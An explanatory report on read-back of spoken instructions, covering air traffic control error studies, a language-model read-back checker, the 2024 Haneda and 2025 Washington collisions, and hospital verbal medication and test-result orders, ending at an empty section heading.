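A read-back that repeats the instruction correctly but gives the wrong call sign may come from the wrong aircraft. In about 1% of messages on each of the three sets of tapes, pilots answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used. This happened 29 times en route, 81 times in the towers and 79 times in approach control. Fewer than half of these mismatches were corrected. When one side changed the call sign it was using, the controller usually adopted the pilot's version.

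Most of the mismatches were harmless. Only one of the tower cases, and none of the en route cases, had evidence that the other call sign belonged to another aircraft on the frequency. Controllers could also recognise the pilot's voice and see the aircraft's position. One en route pilot gave his number as 360 and then corrected it to 362, but the controller kept calling him 360. The pilot kept answering as 362 through several more messages, including an approach clearance, and nothing went wrong. Such mismatches still matter, because pilots and controllers learn from them to disregard the part of the read-back that shows who is speaking.

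The one tower case was more serious. Two flights of the same airline, spoken as "two-eighteen" and "ten-eighteen", were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer one to land, and the other accepted the clearance. The nearer aircraft landed without incident because its crew either had heard the clearance or acted as if they had. On the approach tapes, the wrong aircraft answered seven times, and the controller caught the error each time.

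Because such cases are rare on tape, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han studied reports that pilots and controllers voluntarily sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System between July 1991 and May 1996. They found 504 reports of communication problems unrelated to equipment and kept 386 that had enough detail. Similar call signs on the same frequency were the most common contributing factor, cited in 15% of the reports, ahead of pilots' expectations at 13% and controllers' workload at 11%. Similar call signs were mentioned in 54% of the 68 reports in which the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance, and in three of the seven reports of near mid-air collisions.

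### Errors that reach the incident reports

The 386 reports contained 407 communication errors. In 47% of them, the pilot read back the clearance incorrectly and the controller did not notice. Another 25% involved no read-back. In one of these, a first officer asked to fly direct to a navigation point, and the controller answered "unable". The captain heard "when able". Because the first officer replied with only the flight number and did not repeat the controller's answer, the controller had no chance to discover the misunderstanding.

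In a further 18% of reports (73), the controller issued the wrong clearance, the pilot read it back accurately, and the controller still didn't notice the mistake. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050, and another said right when he meant left. A controller who checks only that the read-back matches what he said will miss this kind of mistake. Almost a third of the 73 reports involved aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.

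Cardosi and colleagues also include in this group cases where a pilot says what he is doing or about to do and the controller should have noticed a problem. The reports they studied contain only a few such cases. The KLM first officer's "we're now at takeoff" at Tenerife would fit.

The reports are good evidence of how errors happen but poor evidence of how often. Most errors that controllers correct are never reported, because they had no consequences. A pilot who was about to fly at the wrong altitude has more reason to file a report than one who tuned to the wrong frequency. Altitudes therefore account for 47% of the read-back errors that controllers missed in the reports, although pilots got them wrong least often on the approach tapes. The reports also rely on the memory of people who had just misheard something, and usually give only one side of the exchange.

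### How much difference does the rule make?

None of these studies compares traffic with and without read-back, so none measures what the rule prevents. The tapes suggest a rough upper limit on its direct effect. Controllers corrected about one error every two hours on an en route frequency, one every four hours in a tower and one an hour in approach control. Across a whole country, that adds up to a very large number of corrections a year.

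Pilots or controllers would have noticed some of these errors anyway. On one approach tape, a pilot given a heading of 080 read back 060 and then, without prompting, called again to check. Cardosi and colleagues think someone else in the cockpit had probably questioned it. Radar would reveal other errors once the aircraft began to turn or climb, though perhaps too late. A pilot who relies on the controller to catch mistakes may also listen less carefully or skip a question he ought to ask, so the read-back may cause some of the errors it catches.

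Controllers corrected dozens of errors in 143 hours of tape. Pilots might have noticed some of these errors themselves, and relying on read-back may make them more careless, but it seems unlikely that these effects would cancel out the whole benefit. A proper test would count wrong turns, climbs and runway entries before and after an authority made read-back compulsory, or compare simulator crews who read back with crews who only acknowledge.

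Controllers can also send clearances as text, over a system called data link. Cardosi and colleagues expected this to relieve crowded frequencies and stop pilots from accepting messages meant for other aircraft. But a controller can still send a message to the wrong aircraft or type the wrong figure, and a pilot can still transpose digits when reading.

### Software that listens to the read-back

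Controllers monitor read-backs poorly while planning their next message, so researchers have tried to automate the check. The software compares the controller's instruction with the pilot's reply and raises an alert if they do not match. A 2017 prototype from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, did this for control towers, using speech recognition and hand-written rules. HAAWAII, a European project that published results in 2021 and 2022, looked for mismatches in en route traffic controlled from Iceland. As with any such system, catching more errors also meant raising more false alarms.

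Rules are brittle because pilots shorten and rearrange what they repeat. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a language model instead. Their system works in four steps:

1. A small classifier compares the instruction with the reply and makes a first guess: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard, or not a read-back at all.
2. The system retrieves similar exchanges that already have labels, up to four for each category.
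3. The language model works out the purpose and key values of both messages, such as a climb and its altitude, compares them and chooses the final label.
4. If it finds a fault, the system explains the fault and proposes a corrected read-back.

SCOPE labeled 91.05% of 1,140 test exchanges correctly, compared with 87.02% for the small classifier alone and 25.61% for matching by hand-written patterns. The language model helped most with incorrect read-backs, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%, because a single changed digit has little effect on how the classifier represents a sentence as a whole. Deng and colleagues also tested seven high-risk types of message separately. Accuracy was lowest, at about 93%, for clearances to line up on a runway or take off.

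These figures are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a control room. The conversations were real ones from Chinese airports and airspace, but real errors are so rare that Deng and colleagues made most of the faulty examples by changing or deleting items in correct read-backs. As a result, about 44% of the test exchanges were faulty, compared with under 1% on the Volpe tapes. Trained controllers also transcribed the recordings, whereas a live system would depend on speech recognition.

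False alarms are a serious problem because real errors are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags only 3% of correct read-backs. In 10,000 read-backs with 100 errors, it would raise 95 true alarms and 297 false ones. If controllers already catch 60 of the 100 errors, as in approach control, only about 38 of the 392 alarms, or one in ten, would flag an error they had missed. Controllers may stop looking at the alarms once they learn that nine in ten are useless.

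SCOPE also has a reported correction rate of 96.63% for faulty read-backs, but correction is almost automatic once the system has found a fault, because it only has to take the controller's instruction and move the call sign to the end. It is also unclear which read-backs the rate covers. The count includes 284 incorrect read-backs, but the test set has only 268, so it may cover the exchanges that the system flagged and leave out some that it missed.

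The correction copies the controller's words, so it also cannot help when the controller gave the wrong clearance. If a controller says heading 200 but means 050, a pilot's accurate read-back of 200 would be labeled "correct". Catching this error would require information beyond the two messages, and Deng and colleagues plan to add radar tracks and flight plans.

Any alert also has to arrive before the aircraft moves. The system was too slow with the full-size language model, so Deng and colleagues switched to a smaller one, which took 3.17 seconds on average and was right 88% of the time. They estimate that a pilot takes one to three seconds to read back an instruction and that the aircraft then takes about 4.7 seconds to respond. An alert would therefore often come in time, but the controller would have only a second or two to hear it, understand it and speak.

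## Why can a correct read-back be followed by the wrong action?

On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Haneda airport in Tokyo and struck a Japan Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died. All 379 people on the A350 escaped before fire destroyed it. The Coast Guard crew had read back their last instruction correctly, and the controller had checked the read-back and found no error.

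The main evidence is in the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), which includes extracts from both cockpit voice recorders. When the board published a second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), it still planned to hold public hearings and collect comments for a final report, so its account of the causes may change.

### Eleven seconds in the cockpit

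The Coast Guard aircraft, a twin-propeller Dash 8, was taking relief supplies to Niigata after an earthquake the day before. A generator fault had delayed it, and the captain wanted to hurry, partly so his crew could get home that night. At 17:45:10 the first officer called the tower controller for Runway 34R.

The controller answered at 17:45:14, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5". A holding point is the place on a taxiway where an aircraft must stop before the runway, and C5 is a taxiway that joins Runway 34R partway along its length. The first officer of the aircraft, call sign JA722A, read back, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you." The captain repeated "Number one" and then "C5", and added "No problem". "Yes, no problem!" said the first officer. At 17:45:25 the captain said, "Yes, well, Before Takeoff Checklist".

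Coast Guard crews run that checklist after they receive clearance to enter the runway, but nobody had given this crew that clearance. The aircraft crossed the holding point at 17:46:13 and stopped on the centreline at about 17:46:47, ready for take-off. It stood there for forty seconds until the A350 hit it from behind.

### What "Number one" meant

The A350 was about to land, and another arrival was about 13 kilometres behind it. The controller wanted to fit a departure between them, but the wake turbulence from a long-haul jet could disturb the second landing. The Coast Guard aircraft would not cause that problem, and it could skip the queue by entering the runway at C5, the nearest taxiway. "Number one" therefore meant first among the departing aircraft, after the A350 had landed.

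The captain thought he was skipping the queue because the controllers were giving him priority for the relief supplies he had mentioned when he filed his flight plan. The controller knew about the supplies but had decided that the flight needed no priority. Everything the captain heard, and the short route to C5, fitted his explanation as well as the controller's.

Japanese procedures did not help him choose between them. They gave controllers a standard phrase for an aircraft's place in the landing order but none for its place in the take-off order. Controllers numbered landings and departures separately and had no number for an aircraft's place in the combined order for using the runway. At 17:45:55 the same controller told the second arrival that it was second to land, which made the A350 first. The A350 and the Coast Guard aircraft were therefore both number one for the same runway, and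 the A350 was about to use it.

The Coast Guard crew had little chance to discover this by listening. The controller cleared the A350 to land at 17:44:56, before they switched to the tower's frequency. They were on the frequency when the controller called the second arrival, but their own base had radioed them four seconds earlier, and they may have missed the call. The controller's message to them did not mention the A350. If it had, they would have had to reconcile "number one" with a jet about to land in front of them.

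A more explicit instruction might also have worked better. Minutes earlier, another controller had told the same crew to "hold short" of a different runway. The first officer and then the captain repeated the words, and the two pilots confirmed them again. "Taxi to holding point C5" also requires the crew to stop before the runway, but it gives a destination and only implies the prohibition. When the captain repeated this instruction inside the cockpit, he kept "C5" and dropped "holding point". Still, the controller's wording followed the procedures for departures from an intermediate taxiway. Such departures were routine: on ten days in 2022, 593 aircraft took off from C5, more than a quarter of the runway's departures. The phrase could probably mislead only a crew that already expected priority.

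### Evidence that never reached the tower

The read-back repeated the controller's words but did not show how the crew understood them. The captain revealed that understanding seven seconds later, when he called for the checklist over the cockpit intercom, which the controller could not hear. The aircraft crossed the holding point 48 seconds after that call. If the first officer had ended the read-back with "lining up at C5", the controller could have heard the mistake and corrected it. Similarly, an AI agent that only repeats its user's request does not let the user check how it understood the request.

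After the accident, the captain remembered more than the controller had said. He recalled being told to "line up and wait" on the runway, reading that back with the first officer, and later being cleared for take-off. The recordings contain no message between the tower and the aircraft after the correct read-back. He may have misunderstood the instruction at the time, or he may have later misremembered receiving the clearances his actions required. He repeated "Number one" and "C5", which suggests he heard at least those words correctly.

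There is less evidence about the first officer, who died. The Japan Transport Safety Board considers it highly probable that both pilots took the instruction as clearance to enter the runway. But the first officer ran the checklist because the captain asked for it, and might have deferred to him without working out what the clearance allowed. In its second report, the board singles out the need to explain why the first officer read the instruction back correctly and then carried out the checklist.

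The second report adds fatigue to the possible factors, as well as the captain not having flown this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days. The Coast Guard's Haneda station had no "sterile cockpit" rule banning distracting talk during critical phases such as take-off. The base's second call, about borrowing a power supply vehicle at a later stop, came while the aircraft was entering the runway. The two pilots may also have failed to confirm with each other that no aircraft was on final approach. Ten minutes earlier, before crossing another runway, the first officer had made that check aloud, saying "Final, runway, clear". The board has not yet said how much weight any of these factors deserves.

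### What the controller expected to see

After the read-back, the controller watched the Coast Guard aircraft turn towards C5 as instructed. It would have made the same turn whether it was going to the holding point or onto the runway, so the turn was not the second confirmation it appeared to be. The controller could have seen the difference only in the next thirty seconds.

At 17:46:11 a radar controller asked the tower to accept arrivals closer together. The tower controller looked down at a screen to check the traffic and refused. The aircraft crossed the holding point while the tower controller was looking at the screen. The tower controller then turned to a jet that had stopped behind another on the taxiway, remembering a wingtip collision at Haneda the previous June.

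Fifteen seconds before the crash, another colleague nearly exposed the mistake. This colleague, who coordinated departures from the radar room, could see on a screen that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be on the runway. The colleague assumed that the A350 would have to abandon its landing and asked over the intercom what was happening to it. The tower controller saw the A350 approaching normally, did not understand the question, and kept watching the A350. The question did not mention the Coast Guard aircraft's position, which was the fact the tower controller lacked.

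The Japan Transport Safety Board lists the correct read-back as one possible reason the controller missed the aircraft on the runway. This is plausible, because a controller who hears a correct read-back has less reason to keep watching the aircraft than one who hears a mistake. A read-back that fails to catch a misunderstanding can therefore make it more dangerous.

### Safeguards that did not need the radio

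Haneda had a system that compared the positions of aircraft and warned when two were about to occupy the same runway, regardless of what anyone had said or meant. It detected the conflict at 17:46:20, seven seconds after the Coast Guard aircraft crossed the holding point, and displayed a warning until just after the collision. The controllers had more than a minute to tell the A350 to go around.

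The warning turned the runway yellow on the controllers' screens but made no sound. The tower controller did not notice whether it was on, and the two other controllers the board asked did not remember seeing it. All three had learned to discount the system because it often gave false warnings. The tower had no rules for responding to a warning and gave no structured training on it. At New Chitose airport, where the defence ministry runs the tower, a similar system had used sounds for three levels of danger since 2013.

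A stop bar, a line of lights across the taxiway, might have halted the crew, but those at Haneda were out of service for renewal. Even if working, they would probably have been off, because controllers were to use them when visibility was 600 metres or less, or when they expected it to worsen and judged the lights necessary. Visibility that evening was at least 10 kilometres. In fog, the lights at C5 would have stayed on continuously, since aircraft did not take off from there then.

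The three pilots in the A350's cockpit were the remaining safeguard. They had clearance to land and had heard nothing to suggest that the runway was occupied. It was dark and the moon had not risen. The Coast Guard aircraft's lights that were visible from behind were all white, like the runway lights around it. In March 2025 investigators parked the same type of aircraft on a runway at Chubu airport at night and photographed it from aircraft on approach. They also tried red lights and parking it off the centreline. In December 2025 the board was still analysing the photographs, so it had not established whether a more alert crew could have seen the aircraft in time.

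Japan has changed some of these safeguards. Within days of the collision, the transport ministry told controllers, as an interim measure, to stop giving departure numbers. This removed the phrase that misled the captain, but pilots use the number to plan their preparations and must now guess their turn. According to The Japan News editorial *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026), the warning system now sounds an alarm. Unlike the yellow runway, an alarm can alert a controller who is looking elsewhere, but it will not help for long if it sounds as often as the false warnings used to appear.

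Other measures concern airports and crews. The Japan Federation for Air Safety (JFAS, 2026) reports that a revision of Japan's Aviation Act on 1 December 2025 added runway incursions to the safety standards that airport operators must meet. Minutes of a government committee, MLIT's *第9回「羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会」議事概要* (2025), cover increases in controller staffing and compulsory crew resource management training. The training requirement does not apply to pilots of foreign aircraft, though officials want to reach those who use the main airports by other means. The safety board was still studying lights and other visual aids that would help a crew decide whether to enter a runway.

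JFAS's *見解「羽田事故後の対応で明らかになった航空行政の課題」* accuses the aviation bureau of following its own internal logic instead of international safety practice. The federation has an interest in the dispute because it has pressed the bureau since 2011 to set up runway safety teams, which review incidents at an airport. Nobody has yet published figures that would show whether the measures work. The Japan News reports that aircraft have continued to cross stop lines since the Haneda accident, but gives no count.

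### "Traffic in sight"

At Haneda the controller and the crew used the same words for different turns on the runway. In the collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, it was unclear which aircraft the words referred to. A US Army helicopter flying along the Potomac River struck an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. Bloomberg Law's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that all three people on the helicopter and all 64 on the jet died.

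According to the preliminary report that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in March 2025, the controller told the helicopter crew about two minutes before the collision that a jet was just south of a bridge, circling to land on Runway 33. The helicopter's voice recorder suggests that the crew may not have received the word "circling", which indicated that the jet would leave the usual approach and cross the river in front of them. The crew replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller agreed, which made the crew responsible for seeing the jet and staying clear of it.

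Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight, and three seconds later told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed the microphone button at that moment, so the crew may not have heard "pass behind the". They answered that they had the traffic in sight and again asked for visual separation. They did not read back the instruction to pass behind the jet, and the controller did not ask them to. As at Haneda, the sign of a misunderstanding was on the intercom, where the instructor told the pilot that he thought the controller wanted them to move left, towards the east bank of the river.

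"Traffic in sight" is harder to check than a read-back of a heading or a runway. Other aircraft were approaching the airport that night, and only the crew could know which lights they were looking at. They may have been watching the wrong aircraft from the first call, or they may have seen the right one and lost it. All three died, and the recordings don't show which happened. If the crew had included the jet's position and direction in their reply, the controller could have compared them with the radar. The check would still have been incomplete, because a crew can repeat a position they have just heard while looking at something else.

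The Haneda controller could have discovered the mistake by looking at the runway or the screen. The Washington controller could see both aircraft on radar but not what the helicopter crew saw, and had made that crew responsible for keeping the two apart. A more precise reply would have reduced the risk, but the safety of the jet's passengers would still have depended on one crew picking out the right lights at night.

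The official findings therefore extend beyond the radio calls. The head of the NTSB blamed inaction by government agencies and other systemic failures, according to Bloomberg Law. ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026) describes an October 2026 Army report that also identified systemic breakdowns and recommended changes to the military's own practice. In March 2025, the NTSB had already urgently recommended that the FAA close that part of the helicopter route when Runways 15 and 33 were in use and designate an alternative route. Closing the route would prevent a collision there even if a helicopter crew misidentified a jet.

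## Does reading back medication orders and test results reduce errors?

Read-back probably reduces errors in hospitals, but the evidence is thinner than it is for air traffic control. When laboratories asked the people they telephoned to repeat test results, they found mistakes in 3% to 11% of calls. In two small studies, medication orders that a team read back contained far fewer errors than orders it did not. Neither study was randomized, and neither shows whether fewer patients came to harm.

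*Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2006) describes a doctor who ordered two antibiotics aloud for a premature baby, including 5 milligrams of gentamicin. The nurse heard 500. The pharmacy was closed, so a supervisor fetched seven adult-strength vials from a night cabinet. One nurse drew up the dose and another injected it. Nobody noticed the error until an ambulance crew arrived to transfer the baby and asked what she had received. The baby's kidneys continued to work normally. If the nurse had read back "five hundred milligrams", the doctor could have corrected the error before anyone opened the cabinet.

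### Write it down, then read it

The standard American procedure comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a council of health organisations. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, last revised in 2015, set out three steps:

1. The receiver writes down the complete order.
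2. The receiver reads back what he or she has written.
3. The prescriber confirms it.

A complete order gives the patient's name, the drug and its form (such as tablet or injection), the dose, how, how often and for how long to give it, and usually what it is for. The prescriber later signs the written version. During sterile procedures and emergencies, when the receiver may be unable to write, the council accepts an order that the receiver repeats from memory and the prescriber confirms.

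Outside those situations, the receiver should "read (not repeat)" the order, according to NursingCenter's *Verbal Order Errors Continue* (2017). A nurse who repeats "fifteen milligrams" from memory shows that she heard the number, but she may still write 50, and the pharmacist and the next shift will act on what she wrote. Reading from the page checks both what she heard and what she wrote. Safety bodies also want the order to go straight into the patient's record, because if the nurse reads back from scrap paper and copies the order out later, nobody checks the copy.

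Writing the order down helps even before anyone reads it back. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who took a verbal order without recording it. When a bowel-cleansing drug meant for someone else arrived from the pharmacy, she assumed it was for her patient and gave it. A written order would have shown her that her patient was not due to have it.

The laboratory sends test results and the doctor or nurse on the ward receives them, so the laboratory has to do the hear-back. UR Medicine Labs' *Verbal Results Read-back Verification* (2014) required anyone who telephoned for a result to give their full name and title, identify the patient in two ways (such as by name and date of birth), and read the result back.

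### Saying "fifteen" so that nobody hears "fifty"

Reports of misheard orders repeatedly involve confusion between 15 and 50. In one case in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a patient received 50 milligrams of the painkiller Toradol instead of 15. In another, a nurse gave 50 milligrams of hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, when the doctor had said 15. The patient's heart raced and blood pressure fell sharply.

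NCC MERP recommends saying an easily misheard number twice, once as a word and once as digits, as in "fifteen milligrams, one five milligrams". "Fifteen" and "fifty" begin with the same sound, while "one five" and "five zero" are hard to confuse. The receiver needs to read the number back the same way, because the sender can mishear it too. If a doctor says "fifteen" and the nurse writes 50 and reads back only "fifty", the doctor may hear the "fifteen" they expect.

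Drug names need similar care. A nurse in Pennsylvania mistook an order for clonidine, a blood pressure drug, for one for Klonopin, which treats seizures. Prescribers can avoid this by spelling the name ("S as in Sam"), giving both the brand and generic names, or saying what the drug is for. Stating the purpose helps because most pairs of drugs with similar names treat different conditions, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. A nurse who has written Klonopin and hears "for his blood pressure" has a reason to question the order.

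The council also wants instructions without abbreviations, so that "1 tab tid" becomes "one tablet three times daily". If a prescriber uses an abbreviation anyway, NursingCenter advises the receiver to read back its meaning. The read-back "three times daily" then demonstrates how the nurse will act on the order instead of only displaying what the nurse heard.

Some rules cover details that speakers leave out. Prescribers should state a dose in units of weight, not as a number of tablets or vials, because many drugs come in several strengths. They should also name the drug's form. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) describes a Canadian case in which a miscommunicated telephone order led a pharmacy to dispense hydromorphone, a strong opioid, as an oral liquid instead of an injection. A home care nurse injected the liquid, which harmed the patient.

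All these rules are based on reported errors rather than experiments. They make sense and take a few seconds to follow, but nobody knows how many errors each one prevents.

### From safety goal to guidance

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits American hospitals, included read-back in its National Patient Safety Goals for 2004. The purpose was to prevent errors from misheard medication orders and make sure that staff act on critical test results, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* (JCAHO is an earlier abbreviation of the commission's name). The 2006 wording had the same steps as the council's procedure: write the order down or enter it into a computer, read it back, and get confirmation.

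By 2017, the commission had moved the requirement from the safety goals to its ordinary standards for patient care. Staff had to record and read back verbal orders and critical test results reported aloud before acting on them.

On 1 January 2026 the Joint Commission removed this requirement from its hospital manual. The commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) lists it as deleted, with a standard label meaning that the commission either replaced it with a more direct requirement or moved it to the guide that its inspectors use. The label does not specify which. The deletion was part of a cut that eliminated 48% of the commission's hospital requirements (Joint Commission, 2025).

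Three requirements on verbal orders remain, according to a training webinar in the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) series. Hospitals must keep verbal medication orders to a minimum, let only authorised staff accept and record them, and have the prescriber date, time and authenticate every order. None of these mentions read-back. According to the webinar, the commission's expectations of hospitals have not changed, so the commission does not seem to have intended to discourage read-back.

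Another rule still supports read-back. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, sets conditions that hospitals must meet to take part in them. In its guidance to inspectors, CMS expects hospital policies on verbal orders to include "a read-back and verification process" and tells inspectors to check for one. An American hospital that dropped read-back for verbal orders in 2026 would therefore risk criticism from federal inspectors.

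Test results have less protection because the CMS passage is about orders. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require hospitals to define critical results, decide who reports them to whom, set time limits for reporting, and check whether those limits are met. They do not mention read-back, so a hospital could meet that goal even if it reported a wrong number, provided it did so on time.

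### Counting mistakes in telephoned results

The best-known study of test results borrowed its method from aviation. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) asked the people who took 822 telephone calls from laboratories to repeat the message. The researchers found 29 errors, or 3.5% of calls (95% interval about 2.5% to 5%), so such mistakes are not rare.

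A later study at Tygerberg Hospital in South Africa, *An audit on the reporting of critical results in a tertiary institute*, found errors about three times as often. For a month, staff who telephoned critical chemistry results asked the recipient to repeat the patient's name, folder number and results. They made 472 calls and detected 51 errors (10.8%). Nearly two-thirds of the errors were in the folder number, and about three were in the patient's name.

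Errors in folder numbers explain most of the gap between the two studies. Without them, the Tygerberg rate would be 3.8%, close to the earlier figure, although the two studies may not have counted the same items. These errors still matter because a doctor who writes down the wrong number may look up another patient's record or fail to find the result again.

Both studies show that read-back exposes errors, even without a comparison group, because each error came to light when the recipient repeated the message. But they can't show how many errors remained. Cardosi's analysts could replay tapes to find missed errors, whereas a telephone study that counts only errors noticed during the call leaves out any that got past the hear-back. The laboratory staff also knew they were looking for errors, which probably made them listen more carefully than usual.

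Some of the errors would have come to light without a read-back, because a doctor may doubt a result that does not fit the patient or check the computer before starting treatment. Others would have gone unnoticed. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient whose blood sugar was 85, which is normal. Someone either said or heard the result as 353, and the patient received 10 units of insulin. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so the error could have been dangerous, and a reading of 353 would not surprise a nurse caring for a patient with diabetes.

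### Reading back orders on ward rounds

MDedge's *Simple Read-Back System Drops Pediatric Unit's Medical Errors to Zero* describes the most quoted result for medication orders, from Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center. On ward rounds there, a senior doctor spoke each order in the patient's room, and a resident (a doctor in training) typed it into a computer. For five days, a senior doctor checked every order without telling the residents and found that 7 of 77 were wrong (9.1%). Most were dosage errors that would not have endangered the patient, but in two cases the resident had entered the wrong drug. The team then introduced read-back, in which the resident read the orders aloud before leaving the room and the senior doctor signed them only if they were correct. Over the next five days of checks, none of 75 orders was wrong. Read-back added less than 90 seconds to each visit.

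Cincinnati Children's own release, *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, gives 70 orders for the first period instead of 77. The correct number must be 77, because no whole number of errors in 70 orders gives a rate of 9.1%.

If read-back had made no difference, a split as uneven as seven errors to none would arise by chance just over 1% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but with no errors in 75 orders, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%. The study also compared two short periods in one unit, so other changes between them, such as which residents were on duty, could have contributed. Michael Vossmeyer, who led it, called it "a small study" and planned a follow-up to see whether the improvement lasted. He presented the results as a conference poster in 2006.

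A larger and more informative Canadian study came eleven years later. In *Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors*, Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk followed rounds in two intensive care units at Regina General Hospital in 2016. A doctor who was not leading the discussion wrote the orders on paper. On some rounds, a nurse then read them aloud to the whole team. Mailman, a pharmacist, recorded every medication order that somebody later had to clarify and how long he spent resolving it.

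| | Read back | Not read back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds observed | 52 | 72 |
| Rounds with at least one error | 11 (21%) | 55 (76%) |
| Errors per round | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Most errors on one round | 2 | 9 |
| Pharmacist's time on errors, per round | 1.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

Mailman and colleagues report errors and minutes per round as medians, but these figures are probably averages. Four-fifths of the rounds with read-back had no errors, so the median number of errors in those rounds must have been zero. The time figures also equal the errors per round multiplied by the typical time to fix one error, which was 3.8 minutes with read-back and 4.3 without.

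With about 42 orders a round, the error rate was roughly 5% without read-back and under 1% with it. That is a big difference, but the senior doctor on each round chose whether to use read-back, and those who chose it may also have given clearer orders or run calmer rounds. Mailman collected all the data himself and must have known which rounds had used read-back. The team members did not know he was recording errors, which removes one source of bias but not these two.

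The study counted any order that needed clarifying as an error, including illegible ones, and did not grade errors by severity. A nurse who reads a doctor's handwriting aloud will notice an illegible word at once, so some of the benefit may have come from having a second person read the orders. The whole team also listened to the read-back, which was meant to check whether the orders were appropriate as well as accurate.

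Read-back took an average of 34 seconds per patient, or about four minutes for a round of about seven patients. At least six people stood and listened during that time, whereas the pharmacist saved seven and a half minutes of his own time. Mailman and colleagues note that they did not count the time that nurses and other pharmacy staff also lost to each error. Even so, read-back is justified here more by safer orders than by saved time. The hospital made it standard practice after the study.

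Both studies took place on ward rounds, where the speaker and the writer were in the same room. Neither tested telephone orders, which the safety rules were mainly written for. Read-back may well catch more errors over the telephone, since mishearing is more likely, but only one person is listening to check what is read back.

### Are spoken orders more dangerous in the first place?

The main study comparing verbal and written orders found a lower error rate for verbal orders, although safety bodies assume they are riskier. West, Levine and colleagues (1994), in *Pediatric Medication Order Error Rates Related to the Mode of Order Transmission*, recorded every order for medication and intravenous fluid at a children's hospital over three months. They found 2.6 errors per 1,000 verbal orders, compared with 8.5 for handwritten orders and 6.3 for orders entered into a computer.

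Part of this result is plausible. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that verbal orders tend to be simpler, that nobody has to decipher handwriting, and that the nurse can ask a question on the spot. The data fit the first reason, since error rates did not differ between the three methods for drugs that doctors seldom ordered aloud, which West and colleagues presumed to be more complex.

A bigger problem is how the hospital found errors. Its pharmacy reviewed orders before dispensing, and nurses filed incident reports when something went wrong. A pharmacist can see that a handwritten order is unclear or incomplete. But if a nurse mishears a dose as "fifty" and writes 50, the pharmacist sees a complete, legible order, perhaps for a normal dose. There is no record of what the doctor said, and neither the doctor nor the nurse knows there is an error to report.

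Verbal orders would have been as error-prone as handwritten ones if the hospital missed about 70% of the spoken errors that it would have caught in handwriting, which is plausible. In Cincinnati, where a senior doctor checked each order directly, the error rate was 91 per 1,000, over ten times the highest rate in the 1994 study. The hospitals and definitions differed, but much of that gap probably comes from how thoroughly each team checked. The 1994 study is still a good reason not to assume that spoken orders are worse, but it can't show that they are safer.

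More recent evidence is mixed and has similar gaps. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* found that 37 of 58 errors in giving drugs followed verbal orders, even though the unit had computerised ordering. Giving a drug by the wrong route, such as into a vein instead of a muscle, was especially common. The error rate for verbal orders can't be calculated without knowing what share of the unit's orders were verbal. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* examined 11,540 errors from public and private hospitals and linked 32.3% of them to an order that someone misread or did not read, but only 0.6% to poor telephone communication. Telephone errors may be a small part of the problem, or they may be undercounted, since they are the least likely to leave a record that an audit could find.

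### Heard correctly and wrong for the patient

A nurse in Pennsylvania took a verbal order for Zosyn, an antibiotic that contains a penicillin, for a patient whose records showed a penicillin allergy. Neither the doctor nor the nurse realised that this patient should not have it. The pharmacy had closed for the day, so staff took the drug from the night cabinet and gave two doses. The next day the pharmacy spotted the problem and the hospital stopped the drug. The patient had no reaction.

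Reading the order back would not have prevented this error. The doctor meant Zosyn and the nurse heard "Zosyn", so the doctor would have confirmed the read-back. The order was wrong because of a fact about the patient that it did not include. Similarly, when an air traffic controller gives the wrong heading, the pilot can repeat it accurately and the heading will still be wrong.

Patient Safety Solutions describes a more dangerous order. A resident telephoned from his on-call room to order a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, without realising that the patient was not on a ventilator. The nurse at the bedside could see this, so the patient's safety depended on her objecting to the order, however accurately she could repeat the drug's name.

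Adding the right fact to the read-back would sometimes help. If the nurse had said "Zosyn, and her chart lists a penicillin allergy", a doctor who had forgotten the allergy would have noticed. A doctor who did not know that Zosyn contains a penicillin would have needed a warning. A pharmacist reviewing the order would normally give one, but the pharmacy was closed. An electronic ordering system can also warn about allergies, interactions and excessive doses, so Patient Safety Solutions recommends that a doctor who gives a verbal order stay available to deal with any warnings while the nurse or pharmacist enters it into the computer.

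Read-back also does not show whether the person giving an order is authorised to give it. The same newsletter describes a teenager working at a hospital who answered messages meant for the doctors on call and gave orders for six patients. Staff did not catch the orders at once because they were medically reasonable, and he could have confirmed each one in a read-back. Nurses who are asked how they know who is on the telephone usually say that they recognise the voice.

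### How often staff skip it

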